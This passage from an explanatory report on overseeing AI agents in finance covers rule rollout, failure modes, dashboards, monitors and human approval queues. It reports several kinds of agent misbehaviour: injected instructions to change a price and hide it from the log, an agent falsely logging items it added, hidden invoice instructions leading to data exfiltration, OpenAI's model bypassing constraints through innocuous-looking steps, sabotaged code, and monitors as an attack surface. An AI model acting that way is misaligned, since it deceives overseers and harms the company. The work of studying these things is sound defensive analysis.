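Styra's commercial version of OPA compares whole sets of rules instead. Styra's *Testing policy updates with Live Impact Analysis* describes how an engineer sends a candidate bundle to a running server and chooses the share of live traffic to sample. The server evaluates those requests under both versions and lists the differences. In the example, a new rule lets the user "tester" delete their own data, and the output shows exactly those requests changing from false to true. The comparison covers only rules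 and data inside the bundle, so it would not suit a rule that depends on a separate live feed of supplier records. Open Policy Agent has begun bringing both Styra tools into its own open-source organisation.

Running a rule in log-only mode is most useful when the rule depends on a classifier's score. AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks, then having people label samples from the high, middle and low ranges before choosing a threshold.

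### A small share first

Replay and log-only running don't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, because neither enforces the new rule. An agent that can no longer pay €3,500 in one go might retry every minute, or split the payment into two of €1,750. The department will see this only when it enforces the rule, so it should apply the rule to a small share of the work first.

*Runtime governance for agentic AI* (Casalboni, 2026) recommends starting at 1%, reviewing a day of results before each increase, and pausing the rollout if errors rise. Casalboni works for Unleash, which sells software for this kind of rollout, and he offers these numbers as a conservative default without supporting measurements. For this company, 1% is too small. It would cover four of the 400 daily invoices, and on average fewer than one of those would fall in the range the new limit affects. Applying the limit to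 a tenth of suppliers would cover about eight affected invoices a day. Choosing by supplier is also better than choosing by invoice, because otherwise an agent that splits a payment would have one half under each limit.

A Cedar rule in AgentCore can name the gateway it applies to, so the company could send those suppliers' invoices through a separate gateway. A company using AgentCore's rules for the first time can also turn on enforcement one gateway at a time, since AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* lists enforcement as a setting of each gateway's connection to the policy engine.

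The full sequence could take a week or more, and someone is submitting fake invoices now. When tightening a limit, it is reasonable to skip the days of log-only running and keep the review, the formal comparison and the replay, which take minutes. The worst likely result is a queue of held payments, which stewards can release. Loosening a limit should go through the full sequence, because money paid out by mistake may not come back.

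To roll back an active rule in AgentCore, the company can return it to log-only mode, where it stops affecting requests but keeps collecting data. With OPA, the company can undo the edit in Git or copy the previous bundle back into place. Neither method undoes what the rule did while it was active. If the department restores the €10,000 limit at 15:00, up to 30 extra payments will have entered the queue since noon. Someone has to decide whether to release them or finish the reviews.

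### Work that began under the old rule

Suppose a rule changes at noon, while an agent is processing a €6,000 invoice it started at 11:59, and the agent asks to pay at 12:01. If the engine applies the newest rule at every call, the payment goes to a steward, but if each run keeps the rule version it started with, the payment goes through.

The choice matters for only a minute or two when a run handles a single invoice, but it matters much more when one run handles the whole day's batch. A batch that started at 9:00 would keep the €10,000 limit until 17:00, and about 49 payments that the department wanted to check would go out unchecked. One advantage of fixing the version at the start is that a single set of rules explains everything the run did.

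Applying the newest rule at every call closes that gap but can leave work half-finished. The customer-service agent might promise someone an €80 refund just before a steward lowers its refund limit to €50. Denying the refund would break the company's promise, so the rule should escalate calls for work already under way instead of denying them. Microsoft's ACS fits this approach because it evaluates every call against the current context. A payment that a steward approves at 12:10 can be checked again before the money is sent. If finance has withdrawn the payment tool in the meantime, the approval won't restore the agent's access to it.

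A company could also apply tighter rules to all work immediately, but looser rules only to new runs. Cedar's analysis can classify most changes as tighter or looser, so a person would only need to decide how to handle the "incomparable" ones.

Rule changes also take time to arrive. In an example from OPA's documentation, each copy of the engine checks for new rules every 10 to 20 seconds. Two copies of the accounts-payable agent could therefore get different verdicts on identical invoices at 12:00:05, and an auditor could tell why only if each verdict was stored with a revision number.

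The delay can be much longer on staff laptops. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, receives centrally managed settings when it starts or at an hourly check. Anthropic says that a session left open for weeks can still lag behind, and that setting a new minimum version stops outdated copies from starting but doesn't end those already running. An administrator who needs a change to reach everyone by a set time may have to ask people to restart the program.

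### When the checker stops the work

Because every action waits for the policy engine's decision, a broken engine can stop all the agents at once. Either faulty software or bad rules can cause this. In Cedar, deleting the last rule that permits payments blocks every payment. In OPA, two conflicting bundles can put the engine into an error state.

The best-documented failure of this kind is the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, although it did not involve AI agents. The system that failed, Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within quota, so it plays the same role as a policy engine that checks every tool call. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report, which explains the cause.

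On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control, releasing the code one region at a time, as good practice requires. The code would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did, so it stayed dormant during the rollout (ThousandEyes, 2025). Two weeks later, at about 10:45 Pacific time, someone inserted a policy change that contained blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed in every region, then restarted and crashed again.

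The code had no error handling for blank fields and no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn the check on gradually, starting with its own internal projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault in staging. The deeper problem was that Google had staged the release of the code but not of the policy data, which could also crash the system.

Google did have an emergency switch, which it calls a red button, to turn off the new check. Engineers began investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from, because Google had not built in random delays to spread out the restarts. One of these regions took up to 2 hours and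 40 minutes to recover.

The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata, a customer, reported that some of its web orders and payments might not be completing. A company that runs its stewards' dashboard on the same platform as its agents could similarly lose both at once.

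### Failing closed and failing open

After the outage, Google promised to rebuild Service Control to fail open, so requests can go through when a check breaks. Microsoft's ACS instead fails closed and denies the action. Casalboni also recommends failing closed for agents.

The argument for failing closed is that an attacker may be able to break the check on purpose. If a malformed invoice can crash the policy engine, and the company pays whatever the engine fails to check, a fraudster can get paid by sending malformed invoices. Agents' ordinary mistakes also do more damage during an outage, because nothing catches them.

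The argument for failing open is that most of the actions a broken engine stops are legitimate. In 2 hours and 40 minutes, the company would hold about 133 invoices, nearly all of them genuine, and turn away every customer who wrote in. Google's faulty code was an extra quota check, and letting some customers exceed their quotas for 40 minutes would probably have done far less damage than the outage did.

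Some systems postpone the choice by continuing with older rules. OPA can save its last working bundle to disk and try to load that copy if it restarts while the bundle server is down, but the copy may lack recent changes. Claude Code lets the administrator decide. By default, it starts without waiting for fresh settings, but according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, one option makes it exit if it cannot fetch them.

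When the engine is down, a compromise is to allow or block each action according to how easily the company can reverse it. The customer-service agent could still answer questions about opening hours and draft replies for later. Supplier payments would wait, since the company may never recover a transfer to a fraudster, and few suppliers will notice a three-hour delay. A €15 refund is also hard to recover, but the loss is small and the customer is waiting, so the company might allow such refunds up to a daily total.

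Some actions are harder to classify than they look. A clerk can correct a supplier's bank details in seconds, but a payment may already have gone to the wrong account by then, so changes to the register should wait too. An email can't be undone once someone has read it. The list of what may proceed can't depend on the engine that has just failed, so it has to sit in the program that holds the action. The company must review and test this second, smaller set of rules like the first.

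## What the dashboard shows and when it raises an alarm

The three payments to the fake supplier broke none of the finance department's rules, so a steward could have caught them only by noticing something odd on her dashboard, such as a supplier that sends invoices but never delivers anything. Her chances of noticing depend on what data the dashboard receives and how many other warnings she has to read that day.

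### Where the data comes from

A dashboard needs an inventory that lists each agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools. If the accounts-payable agent starts emailing 300 suppliers at 17:30, the steward has to find someone who knows whether it is supposed to.

The agents' activity comes from traces. Agent frameworks record it in different formats, so OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the records software keeps of its own operation, is developing a common one. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the trace for one invoice could look like this, in simplified form:

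```
invoke_agent accounts-payable    version 3.2, conversation A-2291
  chat                           3,900 tokens in, 120 out
  execute_tool read_supplier
  chat                           4,300 tokens in, 90 out
  execute_tool pay_supplier
```

Each line is a span, a timed record of one operation. A `chat` span is a call to the model and an `execute_tool` span is a tool call. The version number helps the steward see whether a fault began with an update, and the conversation identifier lets her pull up everything the agent did with that invoice. The dashboard can calculate costs by multiplying token counts by the provider's prices. A sudden jump in cost often means that an agent is stuck in a loop. Jared Phipps of the governance vendor JetStream, quoted in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, considers this more common than an agent mounting a cyberattack.

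The format's span for creating an agent has fields for its name, version and description but none for its owner, so the owner has to come from the inventory. Recording the text that the model receives is optional. Without that text, the steward can see that the agent paid an invoice, but not the hidden instruction in the invoice to skip the phone call. Recording the text also puts bank details and customers' messages in the monitoring system, where the company has to protect them too.

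OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development" and has moved them to their own repository. TrueFoundry, a vendor, warns that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry records and still disagree about what a model call means.

The dashboard also receives the policy engine's verdicts, so it can show the 24 payments a day that wait for approval beside their traces. Alerts can come from fixed conditions, such as a limit on tokens per invoice, or from a classifier or language model that scores the trace. Fixed conditions are predictable, but someone has to think of each one in advance.

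### What the agent reports and what other systems record

Techzine (2026) describes a vendor's demonstration in which an attacker tells a pricing agent to set the shipping price to one dollar and not to log the change. If the agent writes its own log, it can obey both instructions.

An agent's account of its actions can also be wrong without any attacker. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. In one run, the agent logged that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The user believed this, but the basket held two.

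Some records of a payment are harder for the agent to falsify than others. The agent's closing message, "Invoice A-2291 matched and paid", is just text from the model. The program around the model normally writes the `execute_tool` span, so the model can't reword it, but an agent that writes its own code might make a payment that this program never records. A gateway between the agent and its tools keeps a record outside the agent's program, but only of the traffic that passes through it. The bank's statement doesn't depend on the company's software.

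The company can compare these records every evening. If the traces contain 400 payments and the bank statement contains 401, one payment bypassed the monitored route. The comparison takes little compute and needs no language model. It would not have exposed the fake supplier, because the payments to that supplier appear correctly in every record.

### Two products

ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT and other corporate workflows, introduced AI Control Tower in 2025 and expanded it a year later. ServiceNow (2026) announced 30 new connections to outside systems, including the three largest American cloud platforms, SAP and Workday. The company also added monitoring technology from Traceloop, which it had bought, and a gateway for traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It expected general availability in August 2026.

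ServiceNow's current documentation, *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* (2026), uses a new name for the product and describes how stewards build the inventory. The software imports ServiceNow's own agents automatically and searches connected cloud platforms for others. Stewards register MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, and someone must approve each one. Once agents are running, an evaluation engine scores their interactions for quality and safety, and stewards investigate low-scoring sessions.

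IBM's counterpart, watsonx Orchestrate, has a governance dashboard with metrics, policy controls and alerts, according to IBM's *Bring trust and control to every AI agent*. It can exchange data with other monitoring tools through OpenTelemetry. In both products, some functions only show the steward what is happening, while others can change what an agent does:

| Product | Functions that only observe | Functions that can act |
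|---|---|---|
| AI Control Tower | Inventory, session traces, quality and safety scores, response times, token use and costs | Policies that block an agent or model, automatic responses to detected threats, deactivation of an agent, gateway controls on tool traffic |
| watsonx Orchestrate | Usage, response times, accuracy, reliability of tool calls, completion rates, alerts | Release of validated agents only, guardrails, access controls, "corrective actions" when behaviour changes |

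IBM doesn't specify the corrective actions on its product page, so a buyer would have to ask whether they include pausing an agent. ServiceNow's list of recommendations can also lead to action, since AI agents may resolve routine issues on it with or without supervision.

A function on the list may also be switched off. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2026) state that several security screens are now off by default to save tokens, including those for prompt injection and for agents that deviate from their goal. The default sampling rate is 1%. Companies that upgrade keep their existing choice of screens, but new customers who want to detect prompt injection have to enable that screen. Customers can keep trace data for up to 30 days, so a steward who learned of the fake supplier after six weeks could no longer open the traces of the earliest payments.

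Techzine doubts that one product can cover every agent a company runs. It says ServiceNow can monitor agents well on the big cloud platforms, which support OpenTelemetry, but can't do so "out of the box" for agents a company runs in its own containers. Business software such as Workday exposes less information. Stopping an outside agent also requires its platform to accept the command, and in May Techzine couldn't establish whether the cloud platforms did. ServiceNow has since added a connection that lets it deactivate agents on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

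### Monitoring a whole run

The payments to the fake supplier might have looked suspicious only when taken together. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI reports a similar problem with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions, some of them through sequences of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further and added a new monitor before it let staff use the model again.

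The monitor reads the whole run so far and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can then pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and may let it continue if the alarm was false. The user making this decision also wants the task finished, so a separate steward might be less inclined to approve the run without proper scrutiny.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

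OpenAI does not report the monitor's catch rate, its false-alarm rate or the number of replayed runs. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently frequent enough to be a problem.

A monitor of this kind also reads whatever the agent reads. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a company that evaluates AI safety, told IT Brew that monitors "can also become an attack surface". A fraudster who hides an instruction to the payment agent in an invoice could hide a second one for the monitor.

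### Eight harmful payments in 8,000

The accounts-payable agent pays 400 invoices a day, or 8,000 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose that 8 of those payments are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful payments and raises a false alarm on 2% of legitimate ones. Those rates would be respectable for a monitor that has to interpret text.

- Real alarms: 8 × 0.90 = 7.2
- False alarms: 7,992 × 0.02 = 159.8
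- Share of alarms that are real: 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 159.8) = 4.3%

About 22 of every 23 alarms are false, because there are 999 legitimate payments for each harmful one. A monitor that caught every harmful payment would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 31%.

The steward gets about eight alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes, she spends about 80 minutes a day on them, on top of the two hours she already spends on approvals. If each alarm pauses the whole agent instead of one invoice, the agent is also idle for that time, almost always unnecessarily.

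All this assumes the monitor reads every payment. At ServiceNow's default sampling rate of 1%, it would read about 80 of the 8,000 payments if each invoice counts as one session. The chance that those 80 include at least one of the 8 harmful payments is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%.

The company can reduce the steward's workload by ranking the alarms or by checking them a second time before she sees them. The table uses assumed success rates for both:

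| Method | Alarms she reads | Real | Share real | Harmful payments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 167 | 7.2 | 4% | 0.8 |
| Ranking, with 6 real alarms in the top 40 | 40 | 6 | 15% | 2 |
| Second check that confirms 90% of real and 10% of false alarms | 22 | 6.5 | 29% | 1.5 |
| Second check that confirms 90% of real and 50% of false alarms | 86 | 6.5 | 7.5% | 1.5 |

Ranking helps only if the score separates real alarms from false ones. If the order were random, the top 40 would contain fewer than two real alarms. What the company ranks by also matters. ServiceNow's recommendations rank agents by their number of critical security events, which could put a busy agent at the top because it handles more work. An agent that makes 8,000 payments will trigger more false alarms than an equally reliable one that makes 200. Dividing the number of alarms by the number of actions would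 correct for that. Sorting by the amount at stake would put a €9,000 payment ahead of a €15 refund.

The last two rows differ only in how often the second check repeats the first one's mistakes. It will repeat many of them if it reads the same agent-written summary, and fewer if it uses different evidence, such as delivery records from the warehouse. It should at least read the trace instead of accepting the first monitor's label. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines such labels in a test where agents solve arithmetic problems with a calculator. One trace includes evidence that the agent had recovered, which the automatic detector was not designed to represent.

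If the monitor checks whole runs, as OpenAI does, and each run covers a day's 400 invoices, there are only 20 runs a month, and up to 8 of them contain a harmful payment. With the same two error rates, nearly every alarm would be real. But a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of single payments would almost certainly wrongly flag at least one in a batch of 400, so a 2% rate for whole runs is much harder to achieve. The steward would also have to search the batch for the harmful payment.

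### Reading the evidence behind an alarm

When the steward opens an alarm, she may find far more text than she can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants found the standard trace long and repetitive. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of them noticed.

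The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and highlighted the relevant passages. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

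| Measure | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. With the new display, participants caught errors faster but were also more confident when they missed one. With only 12 people, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the effect on speed includes zero, and the one for false confidence only just excludes it.

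The researchers suggest that the display's green ticks may explain some of the false confidence. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed it as met. A dashboard would have the same fault if it put a green tick beside "supplier verified" because the agent reported it. The tick should come from the supplier register or the clerk who made the phone call.

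### One steward and several agents

Participants in that study judged one finished task at a time, whereas a steward has several agents running at once. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, studied 16 developers who each supervised several coding agents at once on two small software projects. The developers used ordinary coding tools for one project, and for the other they also had ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting for an answer.

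With ParallelPilot, developers completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the average number of agents they ran at their busiest moment rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

The sessions lasted 20 minutes per project, and developers didn't have to review the code, so the higher output doesn't show that they would have noticed a harmful change. Long and colleagues tested the planning screen, log and dashboard together, so the dashboard's own effect is unknown.

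Other studies describe how developers supervise agents but don't measure how well they do it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed 19 experienced developers, each working on their own task in a 40-minute session. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers rely on improvised practices and rules of thumb, starting when they configure the agent. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of one steward overseeing dozens of agents in a business process such as paying invoices, although vendors sell dashboards for that job.

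People can also see a warning and not act on it. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which a coding agent sabotaged its work, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

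## Asking a person to approve an action

An approval gate holds each payment until the steward answers, so it doesn't depend on her noticing anything. But if requests arrive faster than she can answer them, a queue builds and suppliers wait longer to be paid.

Under the finance department's original rule, 24 requests a day take up a quarter of her time. If arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average wait before she opens a request is the five-minute average handling time multiplied by `u / (1 − u)`, where `u` is the share of her time spent on requests. That wait is 1.7 minutes under the original rule, but it would be 55 minutes at 11 requests an hour, even though she would still have five minutes free in every hour. Under the €2,000 limit, the queue would keep growing until the agent stopped for the day.

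### Which payments join the queue

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to sort actions by risk, because reviewers who are shown every action start approving without reading. Under its baseline, agents can read data without approval, and a single reviewer approves low-risk changes. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

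Taken literally, that puts all 400 invoices in the top tier, since each is a financial transaction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of about 39 seconds per decision when reviewers had a full log of the agent's steps. At that speed, reviewing all 400 invoices would take 4 hours and 20 minutes a day, while reviewing 8% would take about 21 minutes. That share is realistic for this company, because its rule escalates 24 payments a day and the monitor raises about eight alarms, for a total of about 32 reviews.

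The 39 seconds cover only reading and deciding. If the steward also has to phone suppliers and each case takes five minutes, handling all 400 invoices would take more than four full-time stewards.

The company therefore needs finer tiers within payments. AWS suggests classifying each request by combining fixed facts, such as the type of action, with facts about that request, such as the time of day or any recent anomalies. It recommends that ordinary code make the final classification. A line in the invoice that describes the payment as routine could mislead a language model, so the model's output should be only one input to the code.

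AWS also permits standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching actions proceed without another review. The company might approve €12,000 a month in rent to the landlord's existing account and ask the steward to reconfirm it every quarter. AWS warns against approving all future actions of one type without limits on their details, because that ends human oversight of that type.

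### While a payment waits

In AWS Step Functions, a workflow service, the workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the steward the request and returns the token with her answer, and the workflow then continues or fails. The steward doesn't need a login to the workflow system.

The company has to set a time limit, or a payment could wait until the steward returns from holiday. When the limit passes, the workflow can notify a second reviewer and then a manager. If neither responds, it applies a default, which AWS says should typically be to block the action. If the invoice lists a changed bank account, the default has to be to block the payment. Otherwise a fraudster could send the invoice on Friday evening and wait for the deadline to pass. Blocking an invoice could make its payment late, so the time limit should be shorter for invoices close to their due date.

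Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests the opposite default for reversible actions. After a short countdown, the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, and the user can still undo it. This would suit a calendar change but not a bank transfer.

While the steward decides, the agent should continue with other invoices. Amazon's AgentCore lets a program start an approval as a background task and carry on, with the held payment's state saved. But the platform regularly checks that the program is still running, and a program that stops to wait for the steward can't respond. AgentCore ends the session after 15 minutes without a response, so a 20-minute phone call about one supplier could end the agent's work on all the others.

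### What the steward sees

AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, with the main facts highlighted. The agent's reasoning is the least trustworthy of these.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that leaves out the agent's own account of its action. In their main example, which also concerns supplier invoices, a user asks an agent to reconcile the invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

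The Cumulative Consent Ledger screen shows the user's original restriction at the top, word for word. Below it are the file's history and the exact transfer awaiting approval. A statement above the buttons connects the history to the transfer: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with the restriction herself.

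The researchers tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, original instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
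| Ledger, with the same facts as the full log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Giving reviewers more facts accounted for about 22 points of the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the layout, which is much less certain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Reviewers were faster with the ledger and scored somewhat higher on questions about what the agent had done, although the difference in scores was also uncertain.

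The ledger had no visible advantage when the violation depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either layout. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file came from a second, which came from a third.

These results may not carry over to a finance department. The volunteers came from social media, had no training as stewards and expected no consequences. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, compared with 8 of the company's 8,000 monthly payments. Hossain and colleagues expect inattention to be the main danger when violations are rare. They also didn't register their analysis plan in advance.

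Their software can also block actions without asking anyone. It records which files the agent derived from which others, works out what the proposed action would do, and compares that with the user's restriction. If it finds a violation or lacks the information to decide, it stops the action. The researchers tested this separately, with no human reviewers, on two small language models:

| Agent | Unsafe runs without the gate | Unsafe runs with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with |
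|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 and 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 and 106 of 120 |

The software detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate set and raised five false alerts on 120 legitimate actions. The median check took 24 milliseconds. The software relied on complete records. When the researchers withheld some records, it detected only 64% of violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%, and the agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks because the gate blocked whatever it couldn't trace.

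The 5% of unsafe runs that got past the gate and the 24% of unsafe requests that people approved aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different cases. Still, the gate looks like the better first check where a rule is clear and the records are complete. Hossain and colleagues propose sending reviewers the cases that the software can't decide and telling them what evidence is missing. For an invoice, the missing evidence could be the date on the supplier's register entry.

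An approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent changes a payment's account number after the steward clicks "approve", the gate should treat the payment as a new request.

### Rules that end in "ask"

Hossain and colleagues gave their reviewers the restriction, whereas Yan tested what happens when people write the rules themselves. Each of Yan's 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for, such as by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

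One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. Before the day began, the third group wrote four standing rules on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Total time |
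|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action (34 people) | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Automated review (44 people) | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| User-written rules (35 people) | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 s |

The group that wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because writing the rules took time too.

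Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although every action in the simulation was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. Their choice was reasonable because they couldn't know that in advance.

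It is less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who chose "never" removed the requests they would have refused. It can't explain all of it, because even when blocked actions are counted, 60% of overreach actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

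An action the user approves is arguably no longer overreach. All 31 people in the third group whose rules required their approval let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would be glad of the call. Yan therefore distinguishes whether the task required the action from whether the user wanted it. The study measures the first, so not every approval it counts against people was a mistake. This argument is weaker for private messages, which 17 of 23 people allowed the agent to read.

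The study was also artificial. It took about 11 minutes, involved no real money or messages, and used the four broad categories. Yan recruited more than half of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar in the original randomized sample. Like Hossain and colleagues, Yan tested members of the public rather than trained stewards working under a company's rules.

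For the finance department, "ask" corresponds to the verdict "escalate". Its rule holds an €8,400 payment to a new account but doesn't specify what would justify releasing the money. The department can decide more of this in advance by requiring the steward to record the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the account, and by denying the payment if the name is left blank.

Yan also suggests that software could learn from repeated answers. If someone keeps approving messages to one recipient, the system could propose a rule that allows them. But in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. If a steward approves requests without reading them, the system would then learn to skip the approval step.

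### Reviewers who stop reading

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. Missing or ineffective review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code that file contains. People publish failures far more readily than uneventful sessions, so these counts can't show how often review fails.

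There is also some evidence from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review agents' code approve more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (correlation −0.56). They may have stopped looking closely or learned that the agent's code was usually good. The paper favours the first explanation because reviewers who had only gained trust should have kept inspecting as thoroughly. But reviewers who rightly trust the code also have less to comment on, and the paper concedes that it can't rule out this explanation.

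Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone proves little because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans may get more attention because they arrive less often and describe a whole piece of work.

Anthropic then had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

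Testers missed about 83% of the commands even when they had seen few prompts, so fatigue explains only part of the problem, and shorter queues alone wouldn't have fixed it. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a steward who answers for the company's money. Anthropic also had a product to promote with the result. But the direction of the result fits what the other studies found, and it gives the company a reason to watch queue length. The steward would pass her fiftieth prompt soon after lunch with the €2,000 limit, but would never reach it with 24 requests a day.

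Another way to ask less often is to hold the results of many actions for one review. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts or discards them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as with the ordinary setup, and users had to respond less often. The system still asks before an agent reads something secret, because nobody can undo a leak.

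The accounts-payable agent could similarly place payments in a draft batch for the steward to release at 16:00. She would see both €6,000 halves of a split invoice side by side, which she would miss if they arrived as separate requests. But the list would still be 400 lines long, and errors made early in the day would go unreviewed for hours. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than once at the end.

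### When a longer queue catches less

If reviewers get worse as the queue grows, sending them more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model of a reviewer's reliability:

`r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))`

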